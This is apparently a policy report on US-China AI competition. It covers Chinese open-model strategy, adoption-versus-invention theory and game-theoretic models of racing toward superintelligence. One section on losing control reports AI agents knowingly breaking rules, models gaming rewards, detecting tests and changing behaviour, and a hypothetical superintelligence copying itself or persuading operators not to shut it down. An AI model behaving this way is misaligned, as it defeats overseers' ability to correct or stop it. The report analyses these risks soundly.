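Chinese companies led the move to open-source AI, and the state followed. The government had listed openness among its principles in 2017, but DeepSeek's best-known releases came months before the State Council called for a "thriving open-source ecosystem" in its AI Plus instructions. The State Council now encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open projects and to count such work when they assess academics. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping put openness first in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's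 *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

Sun thinks DeepSeek's decision to release its model openly was a commercial bet that happened to suit the government. A company short of compute will struggle to outspend its American rivals, so it makes sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency. This explanation is more convincing than the idea that Beijing ordered the releases. It also means that DeepSeek could stop releasing its models openly if its business interests changed. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the five-year plan stops a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

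Open weights help China counter American pressure. A published model is very hard to block at a border. People who download it run it on their own hardware, so a Chinese company can win foreign users without using its scarce chips to serve them. Free models also hold down the prices American companies can charge, and outside programmers build tools for these models for free. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, has openly presented open-source AI as a way to challenge American-led dominance, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026).

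Chinese developers that release open models give up revenue and allow anyone, including Americans, to study the models. They also cannot recall a model after its release, even if it proves dangerous. The American government accepts much the same drawbacks because it, too, wants the world to build on its companies' open models.

### Winning over developing countries

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI an "international public good" in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a list of 13 proposals that the World AI Conference published in July 2025. The plan calls on leading countries to help developing ones with data centres, joint laboratories, datasets and training. It backs common technical standards and regular safety assessments, and treats the United Nations as the main channel for global rules. It does not name the United States, but its call to "reduce and remove technology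 barriers" is easy to read as a complaint about export controls.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. Less than a year later, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global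 AI Cooperation*.

The new organisation sits outside the United Nations, which is awkward for a government that calls the UN the main channel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, a modest offer of 1,000 a year for all of them. A day after the signing, Chinese ministries published a plan that covers access to computing power, shared open-source communities and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The five-year plan also mentions exploring computing infrastructure abroad. Computing power will be the hardest of these to deliver while China is short of chips itself. Models are much easier to provide because another copy costs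 almost nothing.

Beijing has a lot to gain when other countries' ministries and companies run on Chinese models. Those countries are future customers for Chinese cloud services and perhaps chips. Their governments would also have less reason to support American controls, and they may side with China when international bodies write technical standards. Xi has said that he wants China to take a leading role in setting those standards (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*).

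China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the choice as one between an open, multilateral path led by China and an American path centred on export controls. This description is too favourable to China. Washington restricts sales to China, but since 2025 it has been trying to sell American chips, models and applications to nearly everyone else. A developing country is therefore more likely to receive offers from both powers than to be offered AI by China and refused it by the United States.

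### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese planners have said very little about AGI. They mention it once in the five-year plan, calling for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a sentence that also covers AI agents, robots and other technologies. The Chinese term is ambiguous. Triolo reads it as AGI in the American sense, while Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, reads it as "general-purpose" AI, which refers to a system's range of uses rather than its ability to match a human mind. She adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out priorities for the year, does not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but does not want to stake the country's future on it.

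Chinese scholars give a similar account. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tsinghua University, Lu Chuanying writes that Chinese strategy documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". That is a little too strong, given the phrase in the five-year plan. Lu contrasts an American path that concentrates resources on improving models with a Chinese one that spreads AI through the economy and lets general abilities develop along the way, though he regards both as paths to AGI. The report came out of a long-running dialogue with American experts, so its contributors had some reason to sound reassuring, but Lu's description matches the policies.

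The outside evidence mostly supports this. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on their industry.

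Those constraints make the evidence harder to interpret. A country without enough advanced chips would probably emphasise efficiency, adoption and open models even if its leaders wanted to build superintelligence. China's current behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had enough chips.

Some Chinese executives do talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap in which AGI is only the beginning and AI eventually improves itself and surpasses people. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such evidence, citing an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese talk of superintelligence. Wu and Liang are probably sincere, but Alibaba sells cloud computing and would profit if everyone needed enormous amounts of it. Alibaba also plans to spend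 far less than its big American rivals.

The most frequently quoted vow came from Gao, who works for a think tank and does not speak for the government. He told a meeting in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews, and headlines presented this as a warning from China. Even as official policy, the vow would commit China only to preventing another country from winning, which it could do by staying close behind. Such a policy could still lead to a race if Beijing came to believe that the Americans were about to reach superintelligence.

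The plans contain plenty of competitive language. The five-year plan calls for securing the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", and Chorzempa notes its military metaphors about storming fortified positions. He finds striking similarities with the American action plan, since both governments want to speed up AI development and see it as crucial to their rivalry. China is competing in AI, and some of its companies hope to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that its government has organised a dash to superintelligence.

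That could change, and one sign would be greater secrecy. If the leading Chinese laboratories all stopped publishing their best models and research at about the same time, and Beijing began to require licences for sending model weights abroad, the competition would look much more like the nuclear arms race. One company closing its models would be weaker evidence, because it might only want to charge for them.

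Another sign of a race would be a change in who gets the chips. The government now wants to make computing power cheaper for small companies and easier for everyone to use. To race, it would have to do nearly the opposite and give most of the best chips to one or two laboratories. The five-year plan calls only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Building one and reserving it for a single developer's training runs would be much stronger evidence of a race than any speech.

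AGI might also move from the five-year plan into the annual work report, with a deadline and a budget. A secret programme would not appear in these documents, but it would still need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide. Foreign governments might well detect a giant new data centre long before they learned its purpose.

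## The case that adoption matters more than invention

A respectable theory supports China's emphasis on adoption, though it comes from an American political scientist who thinks the United States is better placed to benefit. The theory holds that national power comes from using a technology widely, and that having the best version first matters much less. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two governments as making different bets. Washington is betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and Beijing that wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will count for more. The difference in emphasis is real, but this description slightly oversimplifies it, since the American action plan also treats slow adoption as a problem.

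### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, set out the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued against the older idea that great powers rise by dominating new industries. In that account, one country enters an industry such as cotton or steel early, collects most of the profits, and pulls ahead of its rivals. A government that believes this will try to pick the industries of the future and enter them first.

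Ding thinks general-purpose technologies are the ones that change the balance of power. At first they are crude and of little use to most companies. Each industry then has to invent its own ways of using the technology, rearrange its workplaces and train its staff. The economic gains come decades later and are spread across many industries. By then the original invention is known everywhere, so it matters little who made it.

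Electricity is the standard example, and the economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. At first, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the factory to suit the work. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened his power stations.

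A hypothetical example shows why adoption can outweigh invention. Suppose country A has the best model, which raises productivity by 30% wherever people use it, but they use it for only a tenth of the country's work. A's economy gains 3%. Country B has a weaker model that raises productivity by only 20%, but people there use it for 40% of their work, so B's economy gains 8%. To catch up through invention alone, A would need a model that raises productivity by 80%.

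Ding argues that some countries adopt technology faster than others mainly because of skills. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent something, but spreading it across an economy takes many ordinary engineers trained in roughly the same methods. Schools, technical colleges and professional societies produce those engineers, and a country cannot build such institutions quickly.

He tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of France because it had more mechanics who could build and adapt machines, even though French science was excellent. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Computers spread more widely through the American economy, helped by universities that had trained far more software engineers.

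### American and German engineering, 1870–1914

The second industrial revolution is Ding's most useful case, because the country with the most impressive new industry did not become the leading industrial power. In 1870 Britain held that position, and Germany and the United States were catching up. Of the two, Germany looked stronger in science. Its companies came to make more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and American students went to Germany to study chemistry.

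The American strength was in machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. British engineers had invented many of the basic types. American gunmakers developed specialised versions to make muskets with interchangeable parts, and the methods spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. All these products needed accurately cut metal, so a toolmaker who had solved a problem for a rifle factory could sell the solution to a sewing-machine factory.

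The United States also trained the people to do this. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to fund colleges that would teach agriculture and "the mechanic arts". The country had about half a dozen engineering schools then, and more than a hundred by the First World War. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, promoted common standards, which made it easier for engineers to use their knowledge in different factories. Germany had excellent technical universities, but Ding argues that they focused more on theory and had weaker ties to ordinary workshops. Some Germans agreed, including Alois Riedler, a Berlin professor who toured American engineering schools in 1893 and then urged Germany to build similar teaching laboratories.

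The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in 1913 (in 1990 dollars) was about $5,300 in the United States, $4,900 in Britain and $3,600 in Germany. Germany had grown quickly and led the world in chemistry, but its output per person was still almost a third lower than that of the United States.

But the United States also had plenty of land, coal and iron, and a huge domestic market that made mass production worthwhile. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a lead in one industry is not enough than that engineering schools made the difference. Such a lead can still be vital in a war, even if it has little effect on growth over a century. German chemical companies could make ammonia from air, which kept the army supplied with explosives despite the British nitrate blockade.

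Three revolutions are a small sample, and Ding concedes that forecasting technology is speculative. Still, he concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has more universities able to teach the subject and more computer scientists working throughout the economy. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises Ding's advice as training large numbers of engineers and giving up hope of monopolising a technology that no single country can keep to itself.

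### Normal technology and doubtful races

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by looking at AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. They separate AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which has its own pace (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Methods can improve every few months while adoption takes decades.

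One example is a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed anything wrong. People discover mistakes like this only by trying a system in a real hospital, and hospitals have good reason to do that slowly.

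Narayanan and Kapoor make a bolder claim than Ding. His argument depends on AI spreading slowly enough for skills and institutions to decide who benefits most. They also deny that AI will suddenly escape the limits that applied to earlier technologies, so they doubt the idea of an abrupt leap to superintelligence.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the contest has no single finish line or victor, and that the United States and China are following different paths. He still wants America to compete. Six months earlier, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote with Jim Mitre, listed several races happening at once, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security and the economy, and to shape the technology other countries use. The writer Dan Wang,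 quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a similar view. He thinks the United States should build more power stations, revive manufacturing, and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI.

Johannes Späth, a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, only partly agrees with Kahl. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that there are two AI races. He thinks the race between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post", and that the best models, the most compute and the most talent help decide who dominates. Every other country can get models that are good enough without building its own, because open models keep closing the gap with the frontier within months, a pattern he calls the rubber-band dynamic.

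If Späth is right that open models catch up within months, then China can catch up too, and being first is worth less than he suggests. He could answer that others might stop catching up if the leading companies find ways to prevent them from copying their models, and he does say the pattern holds only "for now".

### What the economic figures show

If the adoption view is right, building AI should enrich a country much less than using it, and the gains from use should arrive slowly. The American figures so far fit this fairly well.

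Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts the cost of America's AI data centres, power systems and chips at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent in its railway, highway or telecoms booms. Yet *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that the construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3% so far. Its author, Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's own model to simulate an economy without the boom. The effect is small because most of the investment goes on imports, which do not add to American output. The gain is about 0.6% if it includes the extra spending encouraged by the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

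Furman's 0.3% counts only the demand that the boom created and leaves out any gain from people using AI to work better. He also warns, in *What If?*, that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects. His estimate shows that a country can lead the world in building data centres without getting much richer from the building. Whether it gets richer from using them depends on how much they raise productivity.

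Productivity gains from AI are still hard to find. Furman sees signs of them "if you squint". American output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure cited in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* grew by just 0.07%. That measure adjusts for how much equipment workers have and how hard workers and equipment are used. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that AI's effect on productivity is small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

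Programmers took up AI early, so programming is a good place to see whether better tools lead to better results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. A software company may need to reorganise this work before it gets the full benefit of AI, much as factory owners had to move their machines.

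Adoption figures look very different depending on what they count:

- **Employees.** In the United States, 40% of employees reported using AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The internet took about five years to become as common as AI did in two.
- **Hours.** About 40% of American adults used generative AI in a 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is between 12 and 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.
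- **Companies.** Only around 7% of American firms were using AI when *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) came out. The share has grown quickly since, but Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

These figures are compatible, because an employee can ask a chatbot to tidy up an email without the company changing how it works. The speed of first use is evidence that not everything about AI must take decades, since people can reach it through phones and computers they already own. It is much weaker evidence about the slow part, reorganising the work.

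Good figures on Chinese companies are scarcer. China's internet registry, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. That is close to the American share, though the American survey covered only adults. Neither number shows how many firms have changed their production, and progress towards Beijing's loosely defined 90% target would not show it either.

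Späth describes a Xiaomi plant in China that makes a smartphone every second with almost no human labour. He also cites the Chinese carmaker BYD, which reportedly builds a car comparable to Tesla's Model 3 for 15% less than Tesla's own Shanghai factory can. Both examples are impressive, but they come from showcase plants. BYD also makes its own batteries, and factories used robots long before today's AI models, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI. The available evidence is not enough to say with confidence whether American or Chinese firms are ahead in adoption.

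### If AI does the research

The most serious objection is that AI might break the historical pattern. Steam engines could not design better steam engines or retrain factory staff. If AI can design better AI and retrain workers, earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly it improves and spreads.

In an intelligence explosion, invention could outpace everything else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that even a shortage of chips or energy might not stop the explosion for long if AI can speed up the design and production of better chips. In the hypothetical example of the two countries, A needed a model that added 80% where its existing one added 30%. A jump that large would be absurd to expect in an ordinary decade, but people who expect an intelligence explosion expect much larger ones.

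Such systems might also speed their own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and fix its own deployment problems. For a company, adopting it would then be more like hiring an employee than installing a machine. Opponents answer that regulatory approval, legal liability and the need for infrastructure would slow adoption however capable the AI is. Steel beams and electrical transformers do take time to install, and a hospital would still want to test an AI doctor on real patients before trusting it.

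Gains from AI have been slow so far, but as *AI is not normal technology* points out in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a technology's effects can be gradual at first even if it is unlike past technologies. Both sides expect small productivity gains in 2026, so seeing them would be weak evidence for either view. Work inside the AI laboratories is better evidence, because automated research would show up there first.

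That work is changing very quickly. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American action plan, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Early in 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeated a report that Anthropic's model Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code used to develop the company's future models. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. Engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

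Code is only part of research, and the programmer studies give reason to doubt that 45 times the code means 45 times the progress. A more relevant figure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is somewhat suspect. But so large a rise in six months is hard to attribute to measurement error, and it is much faster than any change in the history Ding describes.

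*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives a less dramatic picture. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both attempts. The test covered only two papers, and companies have released better models since it came out in August. Still, it suggests one way to reconcile the evidence, which is that a laboratory's work includes a lot of engineering that AI can increasingly lead, while choosing and answering open-ended questions has been harder to automate.

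Adoption would still matter even if AI research were automated. If a laboratory produced a model that was years ahead, the country would still need to get it into power stations, clinics and tax offices before most people were better off. Ball himself writes, in the Hyperdimensional version of his essay, that AI research could speed up dramatically while most of the public hardly noticed at first.

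Some kinds of power, though, need very little adoption. JPMorganChase points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found software weaknesses that the best human experts had missed, and warns that such abilities could widen the gap between countries "overnight". A small team with a model like that could threaten another country's banks or power grid even if few companies at home used AI. Ding's theory is about how economies grow over decades, so it offers little reassurance to a government worried about such an attack next year.

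## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Ding and others who stress adoption doubt that being first is worth much. A different group of critics grants that the first country to build superintelligence might gain power over all the others, and still concludes that no country should race to build it. (They use the word in its older sense, not the White House's new one.)

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers of racing to develop AI. A country that races may be overtaken, and the United States is not guaranteed to beat China. It may provoke a war if its rival would rather fight than fall hopelessly behind. Or it may finish first but be unable to control the AI it has built. Older arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new because AI systems, unlike Cold War missiles, could have aims of their own.

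### Why the winner might lose control

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right. The reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from the summer of 2026 into AI agents that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them.

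Rewards also shape what a system does without revealing why it does it. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is only to look helpful may score the same in training and behave differently afterwards. Testing does not settle which goal a model has, because the best models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

The argument also depends on the premise that a system will usually do better at its goal, whatever that is, with more resources, more influence and nobody able to switch it off. It could therefore harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill lies in the way of a hydroelectric project. Switching the system off might not work, because a system far cleverer than its operators could copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of it. People would have to stop it before it became that capable.

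Experts dispute these steps. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and biological warfare has become a real risk. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it does not help quantify it, and the case against racing depends heavily on how large the danger is.

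A race makes powerful AI systems harder to control mainly because developers can build them faster if they don't stop to make them safe. Rivals also share less safety research. And when each party judges for itself whether a step is safe, the least cautious one can take it and expose everyone to the risk.

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion, that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China would first have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled away, and then accept American terms. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. That criticism is slightly harsh after the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary.

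### The racers' own premises

Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same assumptions to argue against a race. They examine what else would follow from these assumptions without defending them.

A rival government that expects to lose its independence has strong reason to steal the technology, which lets it keep up if the project's security is poor. If security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival has more reason to attack the project before it is finished. It might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

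A decisive advantage also has to arrive suddenly, because if AI improved gradually, other countries would see the advantage coming and could build their own systems or interfere. But a sudden jump gives people the least time to work out how to control the new system, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on it. Losing control of it would be especially dangerous because it would be able to defeat every army in the world.

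Even a controlled superintelligence could defeat the purpose of the race. Americans who favour racing usually want to protect democracy from authoritarian rule. But a system that let the United States dominate other countries would also let the few people running it dominate the United States, and in a race they would build it quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner trusted American institutions to restrain these people, but institutions cannot restrain anyone strong enough to ignore them.

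Katzke and Futerman's critique applies directly to Aschenbrenner and to the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. It does not apply to most of the American action plan, because they accept that a country can seek a general technological edge without racing to superintelligence.

### A race in which nobody can stop

Supporters of racing often accept much of this but say they have no choice, because the other side will race anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to check that claim. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone, even though the result can be terrible for every player.

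Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built an early model of an AI race that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

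and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

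- 0% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if both teams know both

If a team that knows nothing about its position cuts safety, it risks turning a race it might have won anyway into a disaster, so in this case it does best to stay fully safe. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When both capabilities are public, the leader can work out exactly how much safety it can keep and still win, and that amount shrinks as its lead narrows. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.3. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by dropping nearly all its own precautions. The leader still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

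The risk also rises with hostility and the number of teams. When capabilities are public, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%.

The dangerous information in this model is how close a rival is. An agreement to stop depends on knowing whether the rival has stopped, so it would be wrong to conclude that governments should know less about each other. The model also assumes that teams cannot stop and that they lose only the prize in a disaster, when in reality they could lose everything they already had. Both assumptions make racing look more attractive, and later models remove them.

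### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it.

In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. A country can therefore start racing only because it fears the other will, and enough reassurance can prevent this.

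Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show that the contest could be either, despite their title. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

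(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the improvement in its chance of coming first times the value of coming first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from the danger is 2, and in a trust game if it is 3.

In this model, neither country holds back alone, however great the harm, because both suffer all of it as soon as one accelerates. This is probably too pessimistic, since one careless project should be less dangerous than two.

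Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, in each of which AGI may arrive and end it. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, two countries that fix their course in advance can sustain restraint when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < extra earnings per round from holding back

In the case above, where the cost is 2, holding back needs to yield only 0.04 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 0.4 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. Threats to punish cheating also become less effective, because there may be no later round in which to carry them out.

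A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, offers a simpler rule for superintelligence. Suppose a country knows that its rival is holding back. Building alone pays only if the chance of doom is below

W / (W + D)

where W is how much better victory would be than the present and D is how much worse doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make restraint the better choice. If the two are equally large, the chance has to be 50%.

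This formula leaves out the harm from losing to the rival, because a rival that is holding back cannot win. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make a country demand more proof that China is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how suspicion can drive a race. Suppose the US government believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. But if it came to think China's chance was only 5%, it would have reason to stop.

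They also argue that countries do not need to trust each other completely. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not match the game they describe.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. But they chose the 10 for illustration, and a country would need much more trust if the gap between restraint and racing were smaller.

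### What a pause is worth

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete model, because it allows one of the two countries to be ahead. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

Each country either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, whoever causes it. If the winner takes all, W is 1 and defeat is worth 0. In that case, a C of 2 puts catastrophe twice as far below defeat as victory is above it, and someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than defeat would set C at zero or less.

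If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formula, though, somebody always wins, and a higher σ only means that being ahead counts for less. They set it at 0.1. Racing against a country that has paused brings a speed boost of

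B = (1 − s) / σ = 1.5

From these pieces they derive how costly a catastrophe must be before a country will pause. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A country will join a pause that its rival is keeping if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

For equal rivals, Q is 0.5. With winner-takes-all stakes, the first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second gives about 8.9. Equal rivals can keep a mutual pause if the loss from catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the value of the prize, but neither would pause alone unless the loss were nearly nine times that value.

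At a cost of 2, each of two equal rivals can expect the following:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **Race** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

This is a trust game, in which a country does better by matching its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 0.50 and racing 0.45; if the rival races, pausing yields −0.06 and racing 0.13. A country therefore gains only 0.05 by pausing when its rival does, but loses 0.19 by pausing when its rival races. It should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too, far above Katzke and Futerman's threshold of 11%. If the loss from catastrophe is set at 5, the 79% drops to 20%.

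A lead changes the result. This table shows the cost above which each country pauses, and what happens if the cost stays at 2:

| Lead | Leader, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Laggard, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival races | Outcome at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Trust game |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 | Both race |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

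A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability. If the leader is ahead by only 0.1, it would fall behind if it paused and the laggard raced. The laggard knows this and races, so the leader races too. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it can pause and still be slightly ahead, with a 62% chance of winning. The laggard races anyway because it has little chance otherwise.

At a cost of 2, a mutual pause holds only if the lead is smaller than about 0.03, and the leader pauses alone only if it is larger than about 0.17. Both countries race at every lead in between. Aschenbrenner is partly right that a big enough lead lets the leader be careful. But a country that starts level with its rival has to pass through the range where both race, and it gains very little by building a lead big enough to pause alone. With a lead of 0.2, its expected payoff is 0.51, compared with 0.50 from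 a mutual pause between equals, and the laggard still races, which leaves an almost 6% chance of catastrophe.

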